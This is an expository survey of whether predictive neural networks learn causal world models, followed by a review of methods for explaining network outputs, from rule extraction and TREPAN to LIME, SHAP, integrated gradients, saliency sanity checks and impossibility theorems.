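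Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks keep only enough information about the board to work out which moves are legal. Two different boards can allow the same moves, and telling them apart doesn't help a network that only has to predict legal moves. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the whole board, it often produced a board with some discs wrong but the same legal moves as the true board. On the probe, the transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.63 when the legal moves differed and 0.46 when they were the same. Boards that allow the same moves may also resemble each other in other ways, which could explain part of this gap.

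Earlier research on Othello was more encouraging. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes a study in which researchers found the state of the board in a network's internal activity. When they altered that activity, the network changed its predicted moves to fit the altered board. This is compatible with the newer results, because a network may use its representation of the board to choose moves without relying on it when learning something else from a few examples.

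### Why the orbit network missed the forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that part of the orbit network's problem was the division of space into tokens. Each of the 7,000 intervals starts out as a random list of 768 numbers. Neighbouring intervals are therefore no more alike at first than intervals at opposite ends of the solar system, and the network has to learn from examples which ones are close together.

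The network had learned position only roughly. Liu and colleagues found that the weighted sum of those 768 numbers that best matched the true coordinate had an R² of 0.86. In this representation, a circular orbit looks like four blurred clouds. Newton's law depends on distance, which is hard to calculate from such imprecise positions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network may have stored position more precisely in a more complicated form. Its very accurate predictions suggest that it did have precise information about position somewhere.

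In a simpler task, predicting a point that swings back and forth, the map's error (1 − R²) was roughly proportional to V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the number of intervals and D is the amount of data. Doubling the number of intervals therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

Using the coordinates directly instead of as tokens solves this problem, but the network's small errors then feed into its later predictions and grow, until the predicted orbit has the planet falling into the sun or flying away. Liu and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to the positions during training, so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than the best networks that used tokens.

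Even then, the network did not represent forces precisely. That depended on how many past positions it could use:

| Past positions available | R² for reading forces | R² for reading the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues tried two positions because in Newton's mechanics two are enough. If the time step t is short, a planet's next position is approximately:

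next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × t²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity. A network given only two positions can hardly predict well without calculating something close to the acceleration. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and follow it.

### Two correct descriptions of an orbit

The networks given more past positions also predicted better. Liu and colleagues think this is because small errors in individual positions matter less when the network fits a curve to many of them. Someone who tried different numbers of positions and kept the network that predicted best would have discarded the one that represented forces most precisely. Liu and colleagues could identify that network because they already knew that Newton's equation needs only two positions. Researchers studying an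 unknown law would not know how many positions it needs.

The ellipse network still describes the orbits correctly. In these simulations, only its sun's gravity acts on each planet, so the orbit is an ellipse, and Newton showed how to get from Kepler's laws to a force that weakens with the square of the distance. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) holds that a world model need capture only the properties that matter for its purpose. The ellipse is a good model for predicting the next position of an undisturbed planet, and the better of the two for that purpose.

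The difference would matter if a passing object knocked the planet onto a new orbit. Two positions after the collision determine the new path, so the two-position network should soon be accurate again. The other network would fit a single ellipse to points from both orbits until the old points dropped out of its record. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model needs the underlying mechanism to handle radically new situations.

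Neither network could predict the effect of a change in the sun's mass. Newton's law predicts that if the mass suddenly doubled, a planet on a circular orbit would fall to a third of its former distance before swinging out again. Liu and colleagues gave every sun in their data the same mass, so even the network that represents forces could not learn how force depends on mass. It learned only how the pull of a sun of that mass changes with position.

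The figures for forces and ellipses also come from linear probes. A linear probe can show that a weighted sum of the network's internal activity matches a quantity, but not that the network uses that quantity to make predictions. To use a probe, a researcher has to know in advance which quantity to look for. Liu and colleagues did not apply the inductive bias probe to their networks, so it is still unknown whether the two-position network would use forces when learning a new task.

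### When good performance requires a causal model

One theorem seems to support a more optimistic view. Richens and Everitt proved that a system must have learned a causal model if it performs well under a large enough range of changed conditions. They call the system an agent, meaning anything that makes a choice, including a network that chooses a diagnosis. Its policy is its rule for choosing, and its regret is how far its expected score falls below the best possible one.

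The changes in the theorem are local interventions, which alter a variable regardless of the others' values, for example by setting it to 1 or adding 5 to it. A researcher can also mix interventions by picking one at random. By the theorem, for almost every decision task of the kind it covers, policies with low regret under all such mixtures determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects the score. The model becomes more accurate as regret falls and is exact when regret is zero.

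The two coin systems that give identical data can illustrate the proof. In System A, Y copies X 90% of the time. In System B, X has no effect on Y, and both depend on a hidden coin. Suppose an agent scores a point for guessing Y correctly without seeing X or Y. A researcher announces that she will set X to 1 with probability q and otherwise set Y to 0.

In System A, the chance that Y is 1 is then 0.9q, so the agent should guess 1 if q is above about 0.56. In System B the chance is 0.5q, which never exceeds one half, so guessing 1 is never better than guessing 0. The researcher can calculate how strongly X affects Y by varying q and noting where the guess changes. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, its guess may change at slightly the wrong point, making the estimate slightly wrong.

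Richens and Everitt extend this trick to whole networks of causes, including variables that the agent cannot observe. Their proof relies on several assumptions:

- The agent performs well under every mixture of local interventions on the relevant variables, not just under a few.
- The researcher knows how the agent's choices are scored.
- The best choice depends on the state of the environment, so no single choice is always best.
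- The agent's choice does not affect the outcome it is trying to predict or respond to. A diagnosis can satisfy this condition, but a treatment does not. Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem can be extended to such cases.

Another assumption is that the agent knows which intervention has taken place. This makes the theorem stronger, because coping with a change is at least as hard when the agent isn't told about it.

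This theorem is consistent with the earlier one, that observational data almost never determine the effects of interventions. It applies to an agent that performs well under all these interventions, and so already answers questions about them correctly, but it does not specify how the agent learned the answers. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data are insufficient to identify the causal model, the agent cannot learn it and so cannot adapt to all the changes. For example, an agent trained only on observations of the two coins would do badly in at least one of the systems.

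A high score on held-out data is therefore not enough to apply the theorem, even if the network also scores well at three more hospitals. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of a thermostat, which keeps a room at the right temperature only as long as the mechanisms around it stay the same. Its success shows very little about what it represents. A system that kept the temperature right however somebody rewired the house would need to keep track of which device does what.

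The theorem's contrapositive is more useful. If a network has not learned how the relevant variables affect one another, it must perform badly under some intervention, however good its scores have been so far. For the pneumonia networks, that intervention would have been sending patients with asthma home.

### From new conditions to new goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that pursue many different goals in one unchanging environment. The agent sees the environment's whole state and chooses an action, which leads to each possible next state with some fixed probability. They showed that if an agent can achieve goals made up of many steps, its policy approximately determines those probabilities.

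A researcher could let a maintenance robot choose between repairing a machine through a series of steps and fetching an engineer. If the robot is good at achieving its goals, its choice shows which option is more likely to succeed. With enough carefully designed choices, the researcher can estimate the probability of each step.

The error in an estimated probability is at most √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))), where P is the true probability, n is the largest number of steps in a goal, and δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's success rate may fall short of the best possible rate. If the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent on goals of up to 51 steps, the estimate of a true probability of 0.5 is within about 0.1. With goals of up to 501 steps, it is within about 0.03. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the error at 51 steps can be about 0.02, twice the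 probability, so the agent may have learned almost nothing about rare events.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent pursuing only immediate results need not have learned any of these probabilities. They tested their method on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states. These agents violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a small average error.

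Pursuing new goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with new conditions. If two parts of the environment always change together, an agent can plan well without knowing which affects the other. It would need that knowledge only if somebody intervened on one of them.

Later papers relax the strong assumptions of both theorems. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) criticises the 2024 theorem for requiring low regret in the worst case, and requires only low regret on average. It also shows that, without further assumptions, the result cannot go beyond interventions, because an agent's behaviour does not determine what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that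 sometimes choose at random.

Richens and colleagues show that such agents "contain" a world model in the sense that somebody could reconstruct the probabilities from the agents' choices, but they do not claim that the agents use a model to plan. Their definition of a world model is undemanding, since it covers any sufficiently accurate method of predicting the next state from the current state and action. By a similar standard, the orbit network of Vafa and colleagues already had a world model when it predicted positions almost perfectly. Vafa and colleagues also expected the network to use the masses and velocities behind those positions when it learned something new. The two groups therefore disagree less than their titles suggest.

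### A claimed proof that prediction leads away from causes

Kejun Liu's preprint *The Predictive-Causal Gap* (May 2026) is much more pessimistic. Liu argues that training a network to predict can systematically direct it away from the system a researcher wants to understand and towards the system's surroundings, and that larger networks do not solve the problem.

The main example has two quantities, the system s and its environment e, which change as follows:

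next s = 0.05s − 0.9e + noise

next e = 0.98e + noise

An encoder combines s and e into a single number, and a predictor uses that number's current value to predict its next one. Training adjusts the encoder to minimize the squared prediction error, so it also changes what the predictor has to predict. Kejun Liu counts the encoder as causally correct only if its output depends on s and not on e.

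The best encoder in this example mixes the system and the environment almost equally. According to the theorem in the main text, it gives more weight to the environment, but by the preprint's own figures it gives slightly more to the system. The example does support the weaker, formal version of the theorem in the supplement, which is only that the best encoder does not follow s alone.

The preprint's figures also show why this mixture wins:

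| What the encoder follows | Variance | Squared error | Share of variation predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system alone | 2.31 | 0.174 | 92% |
| The environment alone | 2.53 | 0.100 | 96% |
| The best mixture | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.2% |

The encoder's mixture has a small error because it is nearly constant, even though its present value is almost no help in predicting its next one. If the score were the share of variation predicted, the environment would still score slightly higher than the system, so the worry that a network may encode the environment rather than the system has some basis. But this depends on letting the network choose its own target.

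The supplement also covers a fixed target, where the encoder must help predict the next value of s. The best encoder then follows e almost entirely, and the equation for s shows that e is by far the main cause of that next value. Learning to predict therefore led the encoder to the right cause, although Kejun Liu considers this result an especially clear failure. The encoder's error, about 0.05, is just random noise that nobody could predict. The encoder could find the right cause because the data included every cause, which is often not true of real data.

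The evidence from neural networks is also weaker than the preprint suggests. Over 2,695 training runs, the encoders responded about equally to the system and the environment on average, with a 0.49 share of their sensitivity going to the system. In another experiment, 55% of the networks that predicted both quantities seemed to represent mainly the environment, compared with 24% of those that predicted only the system. But the environment's lead was tiny, and only one of the 51 networks that predicted both still qualified when the preprint required a lead of at least 5%.

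The preprint relies more on what happened when the environment changed. The error of the networks that predicted both quantities rose by a factor of 1.82, while the error of the others stayed the same. But the change also doubled the environment's random noise, which only the first group had to predict. If that group's error is an average over the two quantities, the extra noise would raise even the best possible predictor's error by a factor of about 1.92. So the result isn't evidence that these networks had learned the wrong thing.

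The preprint is a reasonable warning about methods that train a network to predict its own internal summary of the data. It also extends its conclusion to language models, but a language model predicts the next word of an existing text, just as the orbit network predicted a planet's actual next position, so neither can reduce its error by making its target easier to predict.

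## Explaining a network's outputs by extracted rules and input scores

Researchers could test the orbit network against Newton's law, but there is usually no known formula to compare with a network that predicts deaths or loan defaults. Since the late 1980s, computer scientists have tried to describe what trained networks do in terms a person can read. Some methods produce rules. Others, called feature attribution, score how much each input contributed to an output.

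Such a description is useful only if it is faithful, meaning it matches what the network computes. Even a faithful description can mislead people about the world, as Delphi-2M's link between hospital records and septicaemia could.

### Turning weights into rules

Suppose a unit has three inputs, each either 0 or 1 and each with a weight of 3, and the unit switches on if its total exceeds a threshold of 5. A single input of 1 gives a total of only 3, but two give 6, which exceeds the threshold. The unit therefore follows the rule "switch on if at least two inputs are 1".

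Early extraction programs searched for every set of inputs that would switch a unit on. If any two of the inputs A, B and C switch the unit on, the program produces three rules: A and B, A and C, B and C. But the number of sets to check doubles with each extra input, so a unit with 20 inputs has about a million. In 1988, Saito and Nakano allowed no more than four conditions per rule and still extracted more than 400 rules for one output unit. Simple patterns like "two of three" are also hard to see in a list that long.

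Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, looked directly for rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions". One of their tasks was to recognise promoters, the short stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. They took some rough rules from the biological literature, built a network whose weights expressed those rules, and trained it on examples to correct them. They then extracted the corrected rules in six steps:

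1. Group each unit's inputs by weight, putting similar weights together.
2. Replace every weight in a group with the group's average.
3. Remove groups that cannot change whether the unit switches on, or that never do so on the training examples.
4. Keep the remaining weights fixed and retrain the thresholds, to make up for the changes.
5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of its inputs with its threshold.
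6. Simplify these rules into the form "M of N" where possible.

For example, one unit had four inputs with weights of about 1.1 and three with weights of about 6.1. If its threshold was 11, all four weak inputs and one strong input would fall short at 10.5, while two strong inputs alone would exceed it at 12.2. The weak inputs would therefore never affect whether the unit activates, and the rule would be "at least two of the three strong inputs".

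The method reduced a promoter network with about 3,000 connections to nine rules, which were about as accurate on new DNA sequences as the network. The extracted rules showed that the network had learned to ignore the original rules about the twist of the DNA helix. Two other learning programs also made little or no use of those original rules. Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that the twist matters less than biologists had thought.

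Fidelity is how often the extracted rules give the same answer as the network. On the training examples, the rules agreed with the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for a second DNA task. On the examples that the network got wrong, they agreed with it only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for the second task. The networks made few mistakes on the training examples, so these disagreements barely lowered the overall figures. Someone reading the rules to find out where the network will go wrong would still learn very little.

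The rules failed to reproduce the network's mistakes, partly because extraction removed the small weights, some of which reflected chance patterns in the training examples. On the second task, the rules were more accurate than the network on new sequences. A biologist would welcome the greater accuracy, but it means the rules describe the network less well.

The method also needs a network that starts from rules. The extracted rules get readable names because the method assumes that each hidden unit keeps roughly the meaning it had before training. Hidden units in a network with random starting weights have no such names.

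### Growing a tree from the network's answers

In 1996, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, published a method that ignores the weights altogether. Their program, TREPAN, gives the network cases to classify and builds a decision tree that imitates its answers. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a classification. It is an example of a surrogate model, a simple, readable model fitted to a network's outputs. TREPAN works as follows:

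1. Replace the true label of each training case with the network's answer.
2. Find the question that best separates the cases by the network's answer. It may have the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?"
3. If few training cases reach a branch, generate random ones that satisfy the conditions leading to it, and have the network classify those too. TREPAN considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question.
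4. Extend the branch where a new question could improve fidelity most. TREPAN estimates this by multiplying the share of cases that reach the branch by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.
5. Stop extending a branch when nearly all its cases get the same answer from the network, and stop altogether when the tree has 15 questions.

For example, if 40% of cases reach one branch and the tree disagrees with the network on 10% of them, the branch scores 0.04. If 10% of cases reach another branch and the tree disagrees with the network on half of them, that branch scores 0.05, so TREPAN extends it first.

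Craven and Shavlik tested the trees on held-out data from four tasks:

| Task | Network's accuracy | Accuracy of TREPAN's tree | Accuracy of an ordinary tree | Fidelity of TREPAN's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

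The trees that imitated a network were more accurate than trees trained directly on the data, and they had fewer questions. They were less impressive as descriptions of the networks. The promoter tree gave a different answer from its network on one sequence in seven, even though the networks were small, with no more than 40 hidden units each.

Like accuracy, fidelity can be high for trivial reasons. If a network predicts survival for 95% of patients, a tree that predicts survival for every patient matches it with 95% fidelity.

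TREPAN picks the value of each feature in its random cases separately, so it can produce combinations that never occur, such as a pregnant man. How a network classifies such cases may be irrelevant to how it classifies real patients. Most later methods also require a choice of which artificial cases to use.

### Larger networks

Craven and Shavlik (1999) admitted in *Rule Extraction* that, after nearly a decade of active research, the field had had less impact than it should have. Extraction became even harder once networks had many layers. Methods that used the hidden units typically rewrote each layer's rules in terms of the layer before, one condition at a time, and the number of rules could grow exponentially.

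Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoided this growth by replacing all the conditions of a rule at once. On a particle-physics task, their method produced almost 1,500 rules with a fidelity of 94.6%. A simpler program that used only the network's outputs reached 94.1% with about 150 rules, so using the hidden layers had little benefit.

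The results were much worse for a network that identified the 26 capital letters from numerical measurements of their shapes. The network had two hidden layers with 192 units in total and was 95% accurate. The best set of rules agreed with it on only 64.7% of test cases. That set contained about 1,842 rules with an average of six conditions each, which is too many for anyone to keep in mind.

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, suggest that networks are hard to explain with rules because a network can make reliable decisions by combining a very large number of weak regularities, and a short list of rules cannot include them all. Their tree, trained partly on a network's outputs, was 96.76% accurate on handwritten digits, compared with 99.21% for the network. On the letter task, it was 81.0% accurate, compared with 95.9% for a group of networks.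 This gap also limits the tree's fidelity, since it must have disagreed with the networks on at least 14.9% of the letter cases.

Frosst and Hinton wanted people to use their tree instead of the network when they needed an explanation. They did not claim that the tree revealed how the network worked, and they described it as working "in a completely different way". If the tree makes the decisions, the relevant concern is how much accuracy is lost, rather than how closely the tree matches the network.

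Rules extracted from some small networks can reproduce the network's outputs with perfect fidelity. *NN2Rules* (2022) describes a method that converts everything a network does into a list of rules, and the full list always gives the same answer as the network. Shortening the list to make it readable makes it agree with the network less often.

Even if a surrogate matched all of a network's outputs, it might produce them by a different process. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024), which concerns models made of many decision trees, distinguishes external fidelity, or agreement between predictions, from internal fidelity, or agreement between the processes that produce them. Internal fidelity is notoriously hard to measure. The same distinction applies to a surrogate for a network, and critics of connectionist psychology made it in the 1980s when a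 network produced the same past tenses as a child.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave up trying to describe the whole model at once. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), describes how a model behaves near one particular input. A curve may be too complicated for any simple formula, but a short stretch of it often looks like a straight line. To explain why a network classified an email as spam, for instance, LIME would do the following:

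1. Make several thousand copies of the email, each with a random selection of its words deleted.
2. Run the network on every copy and record the probability of spam.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D measures how different the copy is from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Choose a small number of words, such as ten, and find the score for each that makes the sum of the scores in a copy match the network's output as closely as possible. LIME minimises the squared errors, multiplied by the weights of the copies.
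5. Report the scores. A positive score means that the word raised the probability of spam, and a negative score means that it lowered it.

For photographs, LIME divides the image into patches and greys some of them out instead of deleting words.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a program that classified messages from internet discussion groups as about Christianity or atheism. The program was not a neural network, but LIME works on any classifier. The program was 94% accurate on held-out messages, but LIME showed that its prediction for one message relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The held-out messages came from the same groups as the training messages, so testing on them did not reveal the problem.

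LIME's scores can also be misleading. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a network's output is far from linear even near the input, there may be no faithful set of scores. Deleting patches could not explain a model that classifies photographs as "retro" because of their brownish tint, since the tint is in every patch. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest checking how closely the scores reproduce the network's outputs on the altered copies and reporting the result to the user.

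The explanation also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose a model has one input, x, and outputs x³, and we want to explain its behaviour at x = 0. The straight line that best fits the outputs between −0.1 and 0.1 has a slope of 0.006, so the input seems irrelevant. Between −2 and 2 the slope is 2.4, so the input seems important. Both lines are correct for their neighbourhoods, and the user has to decide which neighbourhood is relevant. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the random choice of copies adds further uncertainty, which users should not overlook.

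LIME relies mostly on altered copies of real records, which someone can exploit to hide what a model does. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built classifiers that could tell real records from altered ones. A classifier used race alone to predict whether someone would reoffend when given a real record, but used an irrelevant feature when given an altered one. LIME therefore largely failed to identify race as the most important feature.

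### Shapley values

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's earnings fairly among its members. If the members join one at a time, each can be credited with the increase in earnings when he or she joins. That increase may depend on who is already there, so a member's Shapley value is the average increase over every possible order of joining.

In 2017, Lundberg and Lee built a popular method called SHAP on this idea. The features of a case take the place of the team, and the network's output takes the place of the earnings. If v(S) is the output we should expect when we know only the features in the set S, the score of feature i is:

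φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The scores add up to the difference between the network's output for this case and its average output. Calculating them exactly requires computing v for every set of features, so programs usually estimate them from a sample.

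The formula doesn't specify what output to expect when some features are unknown, and this choice can change the scores greatly. For example, the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ ignores its second input. Suppose x₂ always equals x₁, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and we want to explain the output for the input (1, 1). The output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the two scores must add up to 0.5.

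If we know only that x₂ is 1, we can draw x₁ at random from all cases, ignoring its correlation with x₂. The expected output is then 0.5. Or we can draw x₁ only from cases where x₂ is 1. Since x₁ is also 1 in all of those cases, the expected output is then 1.

| | Breaking the correlation | Respecting the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected output, only x₁ known | 1 | 1 |
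| Expected output, only x₂ known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected output, both known | 1 | 1 |
| Score of x₁ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Score of x₂ | 0 | 0.25 |

When we break the correlation, learning x₁ raises the expected output by 0.5 in either order, and learning x₂ never changes it. When we keep the correlation, whichever feature we learn first gets the whole 0.5, so each averages 0.25.

Breaking the correlation shows which inputs the model uses, while respecting it shows which inputs are informative about the output, including x₂, which is perfectly informative although the model ignores it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for breaking the correlation. They think many people had confused observing an input with setting it. SHAP's theory called for respecting the correlation, but its software often broke it as an approximation. They consider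 the approximation right and the theory wrong.

Aas, Jullum and Løland defend the opposite choice for uses like credit risk. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises their objection that breaking correlations means running the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, which can give correlated features implausibly large scores. In the example, the calculation needs the output for (0, 1), which never occurs. A trained network's output there might be arbitrary, since its training data did not affect it.

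This worry is reasonable, but respecting the correlation has a more serious drawback for somebody who wants to know what a network relies on. A second model, f(x₁, x₂) = x₂, gives the same output as the first on every real case, so respecting the correlation gives both models scores of 0.25 and 0.25. Breaking the correlation gives the first model scores of 0.5 and 0, and the second 0 and 0.5. If the correlation disappears at another hospital, the two models will predict differently, and only the scores that break the correlation distinguish them in advance.

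Neither set of scores measures a causal effect in the world. Suppose smoking (x₂) and tobacco stains on the fingers (x₁) always occur together, and the model uses only the stains to predict lung disease. Scores that break the correlation give all the credit to the stains, which is correct about the model, but washing the stains off would prevent no disease. If the scores respect the correlation, they divide the credit between smoking and stains, although smoking is the cause.

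### When inputs cause one another

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds a causal diagram of the inputs, so that changing one input also changes the inputs it affects. In the example, smoking causes stains, so making somebody smoke produces stains and raises the model's output. Smoking and stains therefore each get 0.25. If stains caused smoking instead, or a third factor caused both, making somebody smoke would not change the stains, and stains would get 0.5 and smoking 0. The data are the same in all three cases, so the user has to supply the diagram. The scores still describe effects on the model's output, not effects on a person's lungs.

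Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, use a causal model of the inputs to find causes instead of scores. They adopt a definition from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, by which a set of inputs is an actual cause of an output if three conditions hold:

- The inputs had these values, and the network produced this output.
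- Changing them would have changed the output, possibly while holding some other inputs at their actual values.
- No smaller part of the set would have been enough.

The example is a network that estimates the risk that a loan applicant will default. One applicant has a high income, high expenses, negative cash flow, no guarantor and no unsecured exposure (debt not backed by collateral). The network estimates this applicant's risk at 0.66, and the bank counts 0.5 or above as high.

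If the applicant's expenses were low, the risk would be 0.41, so high expenses are an actual cause. Negative cash flow is also a cause, but this is harder to establish. In the causal model, unrecorded factors reverse the usual relation between cash flow and unsecured exposure for this applicant, so removing the negative cash flow would create unsecured exposure, and the risk would stay high. But if unsecured exposure is held at its actual value, removing the negative cash flow lowers the risk below 0.5. Each cause is enough to change the decision, which a single list of scores might not show.

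Strobel and colleagues' program finds every minimal cause without checking each combination separately. It groups many combinations together, calculates upper and lower limits on the network's output for the group, and discards the group if no combination in it could change the decision. In tests on artificial data, the program found only 33% of the true minimal causes when it treated the inputs as independent. They also tested a network that selects households receiving American food assistance to be checked for errors in their benefits. Treating the inputs as independent raised the median number of causes per household from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the causes reported under that assumption were spurious.

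The program takes the causal model as given, so the causes are spurious only if that model is right. Every input also has to be a yes-or-no variable. The program handled all the artificial test systems with up to 28 variables, far fewer than a photograph has pixels. Even the correct analysis gave 23 causes for a typical household, which is a lot for a caseworker to read. But Strobel and colleagues state exactly what their explanations mean, so a critic can dispute the causal model without guessing what a score stands for.

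### Gradients

For images, people often use a faster method. In 2013, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman scored each pixel by how quickly the network's output changes when that pixel changes slightly:

Sᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

Backpropagation, already used in training, can calculate a score for every pixel at once. A saliency map is a picture that shows these scores as bright and dark points.

The gradient describes only the effect of very small changes in an input. Suppose a network's output rises from 0 to 1 as an input x rises from 0 to 1, and the output stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, which makes x seem irrelevant, although reducing x to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

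In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan addressed this with integrated gradients. They choose a baseline b, such as an entirely black image, and average the gradient along the straight path from the baseline to the actual input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the rise in the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline, a property called completeness.

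The choice of baseline can hide important features. With a black baseline, a black pixel has xᵢ − bᵢ = 0, so its score is zero even if the network uses a beetle's black shell to classify it.

### Randomising the weights

A saliency map that highlights a bird's outline may look convincing simply because the outline is prominent in the photograph. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing the weights of an image network trained on ImageNet with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. By the end the network could not recognise anything, so a map that explained its decisions should have changed completely.

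Plain gradient maps changed when the network's higher layers were randomized, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, barely changed. Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that some saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in an image without a trained network. They also trained networks on random labels, and some methods again produced maps similar to those from networks trained on the correct labels.

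Integrated gradients also produced similar-looking maps for trained and random networks. Sundararajan and Taly attributed this to the analysis, which had ignored whether scores were positive or negative and had included pixels whose scores were zero because of the baseline. When they corrected for both, the scores from the two networks were uncorrelated. They acknowledged that more work was needed on how people interpret the maps, which matters because doctors look at the maps rather than the correlation.

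Binder and colleagues (2023) criticised the test. If only the upper layers are random, strong signals from the lower layers still tend to strongly influence the output, so a faithful map should keep some resemblance to the original. They also showed that meaningless maps can easily score well on it. The test is therefore a poor way to rank methods but remains good evidence against a map that hardly changes when the network stops working.

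### Disagreement and impossibility

Different methods often explain the same output differently. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, most of whom had encountered such disagreements in their work. They usually had no principled way to resolve them and relied on rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method.

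Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In the two-feature example, the scores 0.5 and 0 and the scores 0.25 and 0.25 correctly answer different questions. But a user who doesn't know which question a method answers can choose whichever explanation looks most plausible, and that choice may reflect the user's expectations more than the network's behavior.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves a limit on methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity means that the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores. For sufficiently flexible kinds of model, the scores from such methods can be no better than random guessing for answering some simple questions about a model's behaviour, such as whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output.

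The one-input models f(x) = x and f(x) = 3x − 2x² show how this can happen. With a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1, both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 in both cases. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The score measures the total change from the baseline, but the user wanted to know the effect of increasing the input further.

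Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) proved another limit, on scores meant to show people how to change a decision. If an insurer's model rejects everyone between 40 and 60 and accepts everyone else, the shortest way to acceptance is a lower age for someone aged 49 and a higher age for someone aged 51. A score that always points the shortest way must therefore jump at age 50, so it cannot also be stable under small changes in the input.

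Attribution can still be useful despite these theorems. Plain gradients correctly show the effect of slightly increasing a feature, and the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to a user who has only the scores. Someone who can run the model can increase the feature and see how the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a concrete question first and then testing the model directly, which may take many runs.

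One score per input also cannot describe how inputs work together. In "not bad", each word alone may seem negative, but the phrase is mildly positive. In *SPEX* (2025), Kang and colleagues developed a method that finds such interactions in language models, for inputs of around a thousand words or other features. Checking every combination would be impossible, so the method assumes that only a few matter much.

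### Finding shortcuts

The best evidence for these methods comes from cases where they exposed a fault that researchers then confirmed. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier, not a neural network, that recognised horses in a well-known collection of photographs. Its attribution maps highlighted a source tag at the edge of the picture, because about a fifth of the horse photographs carried it. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the team removed the tag, and it identified a horse when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car. Researchers studying COVID-19 networks also used saliency maps before they swapped the markers in X-rays and found that the networks relied on them. In both cases, researchers used the maps to decide what to test and confirmed the fault by editing the images.

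Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately gave a classifier a shortcut by training it to tell wolves from huskies on photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. In other experiments, people without expertise used LIME to choose the better of two classifiers and to improve a bad one by removing irrelevant words.

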